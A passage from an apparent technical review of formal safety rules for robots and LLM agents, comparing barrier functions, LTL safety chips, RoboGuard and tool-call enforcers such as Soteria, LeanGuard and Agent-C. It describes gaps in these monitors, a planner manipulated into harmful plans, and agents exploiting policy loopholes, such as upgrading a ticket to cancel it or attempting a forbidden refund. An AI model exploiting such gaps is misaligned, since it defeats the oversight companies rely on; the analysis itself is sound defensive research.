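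In a simple test, every point in the plane with both coordinates at most 1 was safe. The expert moved in circles around the origin, and the learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.4. The origin is safe but lies outside the ring, because the method had labelled points near it unsafe. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, and show how to drop these labels in a region that the system can leave only by passing through the learned safe set.

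They also simulated two aircraft that started facing each other. They learned one barrier function from a program's flights and another from those of people playing a web-based flight game. Both kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested, though at a greater distance than a barrier function derived by hand. The learned functions were neural networks, for which the proof's conditions are hard to check, so the simulated flights are the main evidence that they work.

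The "expert" in the ring example and in the program's flights was a controller that already used a handwritten barrier function. Only the game players' demonstrations show that the method can work without one. Robey and colleagues measured the actual distance between the aircraft, so the experiment could have revealed a learned function that was too lax, but not a badly chosen minimum distance or a wrong model of flight, because both were assumed in the simulation. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extended the method to allow for bounded errors in the model and the measurements, and tested it on camera images in a driving simulator.

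### Forbidden or merely unused

A recording of safe behaviour shows some of the states that are allowed. It doesn't show why the expert stayed out of the others. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the rules that best explain the recordings. They assume that the map and the person's goal are known, that every action has a certain result, and that the probability of a route is proportional to e^R, where R is the reward for that route. If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, their problem is to

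maximise P(routes that C would rule out), provided that C rules out none of the demonstrations.

P is the probability that people would take those routes if there were no rule. The method therefore forbids routes that people never took but probably would have taken otherwise.

Suppose that miners can reach a pump through galleries 400, 500 or 900 metres long, and that every 100 metres costs one point of reward. Ten recordings all show a miner taking the 500-metre gallery. The formula gives these probabilities for each route:

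| Rule | 400 m | 500 m | 900 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forbidden | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 400 m forbidden | 0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 400 m and 900 m forbidden | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The recordings are strong evidence that the shortest gallery is forbidden. The chance that ten miners in a row would choose the middle gallery is about two in a million without such a rule and 83 per cent with it. Forbidding the longest gallery as well raises the chance to 100 per cent, but ten recordings can't justify that extra rule. The miners would avoid the longest gallery whether its roof was about to collapse or they just didn't want to walk 900 metres.

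More recordings help only if the formula accurately predicts how often people take pointless detours. The formula gives only about a 1 per cent chance that 250 miners in a row would avoid a permitted 900-metre gallery, so if they all avoided it, that would suggest a ban. But real miners might never walk the extra distance, even if the gallery were permitted.

Scobee and Sastry point out that if C can be any set, the best solution is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. To avoid this, they suggest choosing from a library of plausible rules or penalising large sets of rules. Their own method adds one rule at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In the mine, forbidding the 400-metre gallery improves their measure of fit by 1.30, and forbidding the 900-metre gallery improves it by another 0.02. The second improvement is below the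 threshold of 0.1 that they used, so the 900-metre gallery stays open. Someone has to choose the library, penalty or threshold, and this choice determines whether the states nobody visited are forbidden.

Robey and colleagues do the opposite and treat the states around their data as unsafe. Their approach blocks a usable route if the roof of the longest gallery is sound, while Scobee and Sastry's leaves out a rule the robot needs if the roof is bad. Treating those states as unsafe is safer, but it limits the robot to what the expert happened to do.

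Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated grid with known rules. From 100 demonstrations, it found the important rules but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so the simulated travellers had no reason to make that move. A robot that used the learned rules to reach a goal in the upper left could break the ban.

The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Earlier recordings of people crossing the empty space had shown which routes they preferred. The method detected the obstacle, but missed some of the squares it covered and marked three other squares as forbidden. Because the researchers knew where the obstacle was, they could identify both missing and unnecessary rules.

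The method can learn a rule only if every demonstration obeys it. Many drivers in the drone recordings of German motorways broke the formalised safe-distance rule, so the method could not have learned it from the full set. Someone would first have to remove the drivers who broke it, which requires already knowing the rule. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines constraint inference with learned barrier functions.

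### Rules that a user adds while the robot moves

A user who is present can tell the robot what to avoid. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes commands such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which links words to parts of an image, draws a box around the matching area in the camera image. Software projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the forbidden region. It then uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to update the set of states from which the robot could no longer avoid that region. Much like a shield, the resulting filter lets the planner's commands through until the robot is about to enter that set.

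In a simulated home, the user wanted the robot to keep out of an exercise area. When the command mentioned the "floormat and weights", the system marked an area 0.83 times the true size, so it left at least 17 per cent uncovered. When the command mentioned the "exercise station", the marked area was 4.04 times the true size and took up most of the room. For a rug in a hallway, the marked area was about the right size whatever the wording, but it overlapped the rug fairly poorly, so part of it must have been in the wrong place. Santos and colleagues found that the poor overlap made little difference to the robot's driving, and they attribute it to a setting that ignores distant parts of the image.

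With the filter, the robot avoided the furniture and the forbidden area in two simulated homes and in a test with real caution tape. A planner that received the same commands but had no filter failed in all three. In the caution tape test, the robot with the filter took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 for a planner that ignored the command and cut through the taped-off area.

The user also has to give the command early enough. In the exercise-area test, updating the filter took 3 seconds, in which the robot could travel 3 metres at its top speed of 1 metre per second. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could not avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

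These tests could detect incorrect grounding because the simulator contained the true boundaries. The researchers always supplied the relevant command, so the tests could not measure how often users forget to mention a hazard.

### Common-sense rules for a robot arm

Some rules seem too obvious for a user to mention, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to generate them. Their software builds a 3D map from camera images and labels the objects in it. For each object, it queries GPT-4o about whether the held item would be unsafe in particular positions relative to the object, drawn from 12 relations such as "above", "under" and "around". It runs each query several times and takes the majority answer. It also queries GPT-4o about whether the robot should be cautious near the object and whether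 it may rotate the held item.

The software then converts the answer "laptop, above" into a barrier function. It copies the laptop's measured points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets. A function g of the gripper's position is below 1 inside this shape and above 1 outside it, so the barrier function is h = g − 1. "Caution" changes the function α in the barrier condition. In one demonstration, α was h²/4 instead of h², so h could fall only a quarter as fast.

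The rule against tilting the cup is weaker. The software only penalizes rotation when it chooses the next command, because a strict limit could leave the arm with no permitted motion. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover tilting, although that is the most obvious way to spill water.

Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with more than 50 constraints in their own benchmark. When one prompt asked for all constraints at once, the model found 78 per cent of them, and 29 per cent of the constraints it named were correct. With a separate prompt for each question, it found 99 per cent, and 60 per cent of those it named were correct. At those rates, a scene with 50 real constraints would also get about 33 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones. However, the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so performance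 on new scenes may be worse.

They then tested the filter on a real arm under remote control. In 40 runs with the filter, the arm never broke a constraint. With a filter that only prevented collisions and similar physical problems, the arm spent up to 65 per cent of the time violating constraints, depending on the scene and the object. But these figures measure how well the arm obeyed constraints the system had generated itself. If GPT-4o had failed to name the laptop, carrying water over it would have counted as safe.

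The comparison with the benchmark could reveal a missing rule only if the researchers had thought of it. People still supply the list of relations, the examples in the prompt and a description of the scene. The model can express only rules that use the listed relations, which exclude "don't block the door". Brunke and colleagues leave relations such as "blocking" to future work.

### Household rules checked by experts

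A spatial constraint can't express the order in which a robot should do things. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, use LTL for this, in a system where a language model plans household tasks:

1. A person writes the safety rules in English.
2. GPT-4 matches the objects and places in each rule to a fixed vocabulary and translates the rule into LTL.
3. An expert in LTL checks the formula.
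4. Software combines the formulas into an automaton that tracks which rules the robot's next action would break.
5. If an action would break a rule, the software blocks it. A language model explains the problem to the planner, which tries again.

One of the paper's examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The translation is

¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

The translation changes "fish" to "salmon" and "fridge" to "freezer", which may be right for that kitchen, but someone has to check. The "until" also requires the robot to put the salmon in the freezer at some point, which the English sentence doesn't. For a similar rule about a bedside table and a bookshelf, the paper avoids this extra requirement by using "weak until" (W), which lets the robot wait forever.

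Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in a simulated household, with one to five rules per task. The rules in one set of tests covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while those in the other also covered objects. The table shows how often the robot completed its task and how often it followed every rule.

| System | Rooms: task done / rules kept | Objects: task done / rules kept |
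|---|---|---|
| Planner without rules | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% |
| Planner with rules in its instructions | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% |
| The same, with experts' clearer wording | 100% / 54% | 96% / 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

The results for unchecked formulas show how mistranslation affects a robot's behaviour, which the translation benchmarks could not measure. In the tests with rooms, the robot broke a rule in 16 per cent of runs and failed to complete the task in 24 per cent. The expert's check removed almost all of these failures.

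The perfect safety score is less informative because the approved formulas were also used to judge the runs. Yang and colleagues rely on the finding in *Little Tricky Logic* that checking formulas is easier than writing them, but even the researchers in that study misread some formulas.

In a test with a four-legged Spot robot and up to ten rules per task, the researchers assumed that the checked formulas were correct. The robot followed all the rules in every run and completed 98 per cent of its tasks. When the planner had the rules only in its instructions, it followed them in 34 per cent of runs overall, and in none with more than five rules. The planner used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and newer models may well do better. The test supports enforcing rules outside the planner, but it could not reveal errors that people make when they write or approve the rules.

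### General rules tied to a map

A designer who doesn't know where a robot will work can't write rules about particular rooms and objects. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules such as "do not harm humans" and works out what they mean in the robot's current surroundings.

The robot keeps a map that lists regions, the paths between them, and the objects and people it can reach from each region. RoboGuard forms its atomic propositions by combining the robot's actions with the places on the map. If the only action is "goto" and there are two regions, the propositions are goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). A language model that is never given the user's requests applies each general rule to the map and writes an LTL formula. For example, if one rule is to keep emergency exits clear and the map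 shows an exit in region 2, the model might write G ¬goto(region_2).

RoboGuard joins these formulas with "and" into one specification and checks the planner's proposed plan against it. If the plan satisfies the specification, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the specification, and they state that safety then depends on whether the specification matches the designer's understanding. In the example, the proof would still hold if the exit were really in region 1.

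RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot, in simulation and in the real world, with a planner deliberately manipulated into proposing harmful actions. The robot carried out 92.3 per cent of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5 per cent with it. Performance on safe plans reportedly did not drop. Because the planner had been manipulated, the 92.3 per cent figure doesn't indicate how often such a robot would be dangerous in ordinary use.

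The researchers started from a set of harmful behaviours, such as blocking an exit, rather than only counting violations of the generated formulas, so the experiment could reveal formulas that were missing, too lax or wrongly grounded, though only for harms in that set. Since the proof excludes plans that break the specification, the few unsafe plans that got through probably did so because the specification was faulty or the map was inaccurate.

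With RoboGuard, the designer still writes the general rules and describes what the robot can do, but the system generates its formulas from the current map while the robot is working. This means that no expert checks the formulas before RoboGuard enforces them, whereas an expert does check them in Yang and colleagues' system.

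## Tests of enforcement on software agents with model-drafted rules

Language models also work as software agents, which carry out requests by calling tools such as "look up this order" or "cancel this flight". A company's written policy limits what the agent may do, and an enforcer can check each call against formal rules before it takes effect. In some ways this is easier than enforcing rules on a robot. Every action that changes the company's records is a call with a name and arguments, and most of the relevant facts are in a database, so the enforcer doesn't have to identify objects in camera images. People also have time to review the rules, because a language model can draft them once, as in Amazon's policy-document checks, and people can correct them before the agent starts work.

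Three research groups have tested enforcement of model-drafted rules on the same customer-service policies, and all report that their guarded agents never broke a rule. But the groups used different rules, so a tool call that one set blocks may pass under another.

### A simulated service desk

Tests of enforcement on software agents usually use the benchmark from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). An agent receives a policy in ordinary English and a set of tools, and talks to a customer simulated by another language model. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 114 telecom tasks, and 114 or 115 retail tasks, depending on the version. In the airline setting, the agent has 12 tools and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In the telecom setting, the customer also has tools and can, for instance, turn off a phone's airplane mode when the agent asks.

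The score depends mainly on the outcome. A program can compare the final database with the expected one, and in telecom it only checks conditions such as whether the phone has service again. An agent can therefore break the policy along the way and still get full marks.

Barres and colleagues had language models draft the telecom policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, then refined the policy, tools and tasks by hand. A policy made this way probably fits its tasks unusually well, whereas a real company's policy has to cover requests that nobody has listed.

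### One airline rule, from text to formula

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the policy on cancelling flights becomes two rules. The first requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. According to the second, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline itself cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. With slightly simplified names, the second rule is:

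∀c ∈ Cancel ∃r ∈ Lookup: r ≺ c ∧ id(r) = id(c) ∧ (cabin(r) = business ∨ insurance(r) = yes ∨ age ≤ 24 ∨ airline_cancelled)

Here c and r are tool calls, and ≺ means "happened before". Every call that cancels a reservation must follow a call that looked up the same reservation, and at least one of the four reasons must apply. The last two reasons also refer to earlier calls, since the agent must have used one tool to calculate the age of the booking or another to check whether the airline had cancelled. A monitor can check all this from the log before it allows the cancellation.

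Under the formula, any insured booking qualifies for cancellation. Under a cancellation plan in the same paper, insurance counts only if the customer is cancelling because of health or weather. (The paper presents this plan as faulty, but only because it omits the check for flown flights.) Suppose a customer with an insured economy ticket, booked three days ago, has changed their mind. The plan rules out cancellation, but the formula allows it. In Soteria's normal mode the plan only guides the agent, so the formula determines whether the agent can cancel.

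The formula could easily include the reason, because the cancellation tool in the plan takes it as an argument, but the agent fills in that argument. The retail rules already contain a condition of this type, which requires the reason for cancelling an order to be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". An agent can pass either phrase to finish its task, whatever the customer said, so a longer formula doesn't solve this grounding problem.

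Another gap appears in an example He and colleagues use to show what goes wrong without a guardrail. The agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it under the exception for business tickets. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids it. The formulas would have blocked this particular run because the agent never checked for flown flights. If it had made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the run would have satisfied every formula. The benchmark gave the run full marks, so its designers may have read the policy differently.

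### How Soteria's rules came about

Soteria's rules go through these steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools, and drafts formulas.
2. People inspect the formulas and write missing ones by hand.
3. They go through the policy clause by clause and check that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, if the log of tool calls contains enough information to enforce it.
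4. For each task, the agent drafts a plan, and an automated prover checks whether every path through the plan obeys the formulas. If not, the agent revises the plan.
5. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a formula.

The first three steps took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon, a collection of longer office and programming tasks. That is far less than the 100 to 2,000 person-hours in Rozier's aerospace studies, though those hours also covered models of the system.

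The clause-by-clause check is a good idea, and few other projects describe one, but it establishes only that a clause has a formula, not that the formula is right. The airline policy grants compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula requires the amount to be either 100 or 50 times the number of passengers, and another requires the flight's status to be "cancelled" or "delayed". No formula links the amount to the status, so the printed formulas allow a family of three on a delayed flight to receive $300 instead of the $150 they are entitled to. The formulas also don't stop the agent from sending the certificate twice.

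Some of the Toolathlon formulas match pieces of text in a command, so they miss some destructive commands and block some harmless ones. A ban on destructive deletion matches strings such as "rm -rf", so it misses the equivalent "rm -r -f reports". A rule against deleting data files blocks any command that contains both "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". As printed, it would block "python transform.py sales.csv", because "transform" ends in "rm".

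He and colleagues also mention that while auditing their results, they corrected wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones. This is evidence that errors had survived both the inspection and the clause-by-clause check. The paper gives no count, which would have been a rare measurement of how many errors such a review leaves. The audit surely improved the rules, but the tasks used to test the rules had then also helped to shape them, so we don't know how many errors new tasks would expose.

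### Conformance to one's own rules

Soteria achieved 100 per cent conformance on all 207 tasks with each of four language models. The best result for any other guardrail on any benchmark was 93 per cent.

As in several of the robot experiments, the researchers judged the runs by the same rules that the monitor enforced, so this figure does not measure whether the rules are complete. With no rules at all, every agent would score 100 per cent, with or without the monitor. Deleting only the rule about flown flights would leave Soteria's conformance at 100 per cent, but the agent could then cancel trips that were half over.

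The figure does show that the monitor works. It also includes a finding about rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls, such as the Toolathlon rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. No single call breaks this rule, so Soteria uses the plan to lead the agent to make the extra call, then checks at the end of the task whether any required call is still outstanding.

The choice of rules also affects the comparison with other systems, because a completed task counts as a success only if the run broke none of Soteria's rules. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

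| Benchmark | No guardrail: all completed tasks | No guardrail: completed without breaking Soteria's rules | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the two customer-service benchmarks, Soteria did much better on both measures, apparently because the plan specified the agent's next step. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Soteria scores higher there only if one counts it as a failure when an agent writes the correct file but doesn't read it back.

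The comparison included AgentSpec, an earlier enforcer whose rules consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. When He and colleagues translated their own formulas into AgentSpec's format, its conformance ranged from 46.5 to 93 per cent, whereas a monitor that fully enforced the same rules would have scored 100. Presumably AgentSpec's format could not express some of the rules, or the translation lost something. Researchers who write the rules in their own system's language and then count violations of those rules give their system an advantage over the others.

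### LeanGuard

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) went further in proving the enforcer correct. Their rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and they proved that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate definition of their meaning in temporal logic. A language model drafted the rules from the policy texts, and people reviewed and corrected them. Unlike Soteria's rules, these stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean and cover 43 tools in the airline, retail and telecom settings.

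LeanGuard allows a call if

(at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurred).

The last condition means that missing data can never count as permission. The first means that LeanGuard denies anything nobody has permitted. In the customer-service policies, however, a single permit covers all the agent's tools, so this default stops calls to tools that don't belong to the agent. That happened 534 times, mostly because telecom agents tried to operate the customer's phone themselves. If somebody forgot to attach a requirement to a permitted tool, the default doesn't enforce it.

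Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model did every task once without a guard, once with LeanGuard, and once with LeanGuard explaining its denials. They then replayed the unguarded conversations through the rules and found that agents had made a total of at least 33 calls that changed data against the rules, in 28 of the 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because a replay cannot establish whether the customer had agreed to an action. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call went through, a result that Sankar and colleagues acknowledge "holds by construction".

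The 28 conversations are 2 per cent of the total. By Soteria's rules, 18 to 42 per cent of unguarded airline runs contained a violation, depending on the model. The figures should be expected to differ because the two papers used different models, tasks and rules, and LeanGuard's replay left out consent. Soteria counts a cancellation as a violation whenever the agent has not called the tool that checks for flown flights, even if the customer had not flown, so some of its violations are skipped procedures that did no harm. The share of cases in which agents break company policy means little without the list of rules.

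Enforcement modestly reduced task completion. Agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a guard, 68.9 per cent with a guard that only denied calls, and 70.9 per cent with one that also gave an explanation. Completion fell more in retail, from 73.9 to 66 per cent even with explanations. One retail rule, which allows only one modification per order, was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, which may have contributed to the drop. The rule is easy to find in the log, as expected of one that is too strict.

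### A model judge as a second opinion

LeanGuard's evaluation included a measure that doesn't depend on the formal rules. The largest of the five models read each conversation with the full policy text and flagged any call that seemed to break the policy, so it could catch violations of clauses that nobody had formalised.

The judge flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without a guard, 5.6 per cent with LeanGuard and 6.5 per cent with LeanGuard plus explanations. The drop from 9.7 to 6.5 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the difference between the two guarded settings could easily be due to chance. If the rules had captured the whole policy and the judge had made no mistakes, both guarded figures would have been zero.

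The 88 flagged conversations from the setting with explanations contained 97 flagged calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. Sankar and colleagues audited the conversations to find out why. The first two columns below come from their count, which sorted the calls by type of action and by whether a formal rule covered it. The third gives the most likely explanation.

| What the judge objected to | Calls | Likely explanation |
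|---|---|---|
| Missing consent, although LeanGuard had a confirmation on record | 38 | Judge error, or a false confirmation record |
| Something that depends on facts the judge couldn't see | 22 | Judge error |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 | The policy doesn't regulate this |
| Passing the customer to a human | 11 | Requirement nobody formalised |
| Missing consent where LeanGuard asks for none | 7 | Requirement nobody formalised, if the policy demands consent here |
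| A call that only read data | 3 | Nothing changed |
| Other actions without a formal rule | 2 | Unclear |

The clearest judge errors concern roaming. An agent is allowed to switch on roaming for a customer who is abroad. In 18 cases, the simulator had reported that the line was abroad, and LeanGuard used this fact but the judge did not.

The unformalised requirements are real gaps in the specification. Besides premature transfers to a human, the audit mentions a limit on the total extra data a customer may buy and a requirement to collect all the items for an exchange before starting it. Enforcing the data limit requires adding up purchases over several calls, so a rule that checks each purchase separately would miss violations.

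The false confirmation records are a grounding problem. LeanGuard's consent protocol ties each confirmation to one exact action, with its arguments and the current state of the database, and each confirmation works only once. In the experiment, though, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and decided from the conversation whether the customer had agreed, and it was sometimes wrong. In one type of case, the customer had agreed up to a certain price, but the recorded approval left out the limit, so the log showed the rule as satisfied when the conversation did not support it. Having customers press a button on an actual screen would remove most of this problem, as long as the screen shows the price.

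These figures suggest that a guarded agent really broke the policy in roughly 1.4 to 3.8 per cent of conversations. The lower figure, about 19 of 1,349 conversations, includes only the calls without a formal rule (leaving out the order of requests). The higher figure applies if every disputed confirmation was also false. The true value is probably nearer the lower figure, because the audit describes the false confirmations as a smaller group than the other two.

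Both figures assume that the judge flagged every violation, and this assumption is the weakest part of the evidence. The audit covered only conversations that the judge had flagged, so it could find false alarms but not missed violations. The judge was also one of the five models under test, and the same model played the customer. An easy first test for missed violations would use the 28 unguarded conversations in which a formal rule was certainly broken. The share of these that the judge flagged would indicate how often it detects violations.

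### Three formal versions of one retail policy

A second set of rules for the same policy can also reveal gaps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is still writing it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. In tests on an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmarks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4 to 100 per cent, and the share of tasks completed in line with the policy from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent.

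The table compares the formal retail rules of Agent-C, Soteria and LeanGuard on three requirements. The entries for Agent-C's first two rules come from example formulas in its paper.

| Requirement | Agent-C | Soteria | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer first, by email or by name and zip code | An earlier email lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer | An earlier lookup of either type took place | The agent has authenticated the customer, and the order belongs to them |
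| Refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | The original method, or any identifier that contains "gift_card" | Any payment method in the customer's profile | The benchmark's own payment rules |
| Get the customer's confirmation before changing an order | An extra tool records it | No formula | A single-use confirmation tied to the exact action |

Soteria's formula for the first requirement is satisfied even if the lookup fails. As printed, the retail formulas would let an agent search for an invented email address, receive an error, open the profile for whatever user name the customer typed, and cancel that person's order. Agent-C's version prevents this by requiring that the lookup did not return an error and that its result matches the owner of the order. But the printed formula covers only the email lookup, so it would block customers who identified themselves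 by name and zip code. Perhaps the full specification has a second formula for them.

The second requirement matters more because it concerns money. Kamath and colleagues describe a test customer who bought something by credit card and insists on a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund despite having the policy in its instructions, and Agent-C stopped it. Soteria's formula would allow the refund, assuming the PayPal account is in the customer's profile, though the shop's own software might still refuse the call. Attempts at such refunds are not rare, since LeanGuard's rule on returns blocked 65 calls, 64 of which would have been acceptable with a refund to the original payment method.

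Agent-C's rule has a smaller gap in the same place. Its developers call the formula a faithful translation of the policy, but it omits the word "existing". The formula looks for "gift_card" in the identifier, so somebody else's gift card would also pass this check.

The largest difference is in the third requirement. LeanGuard's confirmation rules stopped 338 calls, more than half of those it stopped for lack of authority. None of Soteria's 57 airline and retail formulas requires a confirmation. The clause-by-clause check missed this gap, presumably because it considered only rules that could be checked against the log of tool calls, and customers give their consent in conversation. A team that judges completeness only by what the log contains can find its rules complete even when the log lacks information needed to check an important rule.

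The other two teams added the missing information to the log, Agent-C through an extra tool called action_confirmed and LeanGuard through its confirmation screen. If the agent decides when to call action_confirmed, that record is only as trustworthy as the agent. Some requirements are harder to put in the log. All three systems check tool calls, so an agent that tells a customer the wrong refund policy breaks no formal rule.

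Each team noticed requirements that another had left out, so LeanGuard's rules are not the most complete of the three in every respect. The main thing the judge found missing from them was transfers to a human. Soteria has two formulas about what an agent must check or look up before it transfers an airline customer, and two similar ones for retail.

### Who can review such rules

In Agent-C, software developers write the specification in a special language with predicates such as Before and After. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate ordinary English into this language, which should make the system easier to adopt. Tool developers also have to supply functions that read the database, such as one that compares a proposed payment method with the original. If such a function contains a mistake, so does every rule that uses it. LeanGuard's reviewers have to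 read Lean, while FORGE, a related system that Sankar and colleagues discuss, uses Datalog, a logic language for querying databases.

The person who knows what a shop's refund policy is supposed to achieve is usually not a developer and can't read any of these formulas, so engineers review them instead. In the experiments on people, reviewers tended to approve formulas whether or not they were correct. The formula about gift cards is one line long, and the missing word could plausibly have been caught by a developer who compared it closely with the sentence, by an accountant, or by someone looking for a way to steal from the shop.

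To test Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, and listed by hand the tool calls that would count as harm in each. They measured harm against these lists rather than the formal rules. Agents guarded by Agent-C did no harm, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard did harm in over 20 per cent of the retail tasks. This is better evidence of safety than showing that agents follow the formal rules, because a gap in the rules could have shown up as harm. But the same team wrote the rules and the lists, so a danger that nobody on the team thought of would be in neither.

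### Using outcomes and rival rule sets

The customer-service benchmarks already provide a more independent check on the rules. Their designers, who had no part in writing Soteria's or LeanGuard's rules, specified the correct final state of the database for many tasks. If an agent obeys every formula but still leaves a wrong refund or flight cancellation in the database, a rule may be missing.

Such a check would have plenty of runs to examine. With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria completed 35.1 per cent of the 114 retail tasks, which leaves 74 runs that followed all the rules but did not reach the right outcome. With Opus 4.6 there were 11 such runs in retail and 6 in the airline setting. In many of these runs the agent probably gave up, which harms nobody. Counting only the runs with an unwanted change to the database would exclude those, and someone could then read the remaining conversations to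 work out which rule would have prevented the change.

The method has three limits. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made critical errors at a rate of 12 per cent in retail and 6 per cent in telecom. Checking the database misses violations that leave it unchanged, such as reading out a stranger's order. The expected outcome can also be disputed, since the agent that upgraded a ticket in order to cancel it received full marks.

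Companies that have no list of correct outcomes could still have two teams formalise the policy separately and run both sets of rules on the same logs. The person responsible for the policy could then decide whether to allow each call that one set blocks and the other permits. They could do this easily without reading a formula, because each decision concerns a specific refund.

Two separate sets of requirements also allow an estimate of how many requirements both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds a requirements, the other finds b, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is ab/m. Suppose the teams find 30 and 24 requirements, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24/20 = 36, and the teams have found 34 between them, so about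 two are still missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams miss things independently. If both start from a draft by the same language model, or both look only at rules that can be checked from the log, they will tend to miss the same things, and the estimate will be too low.
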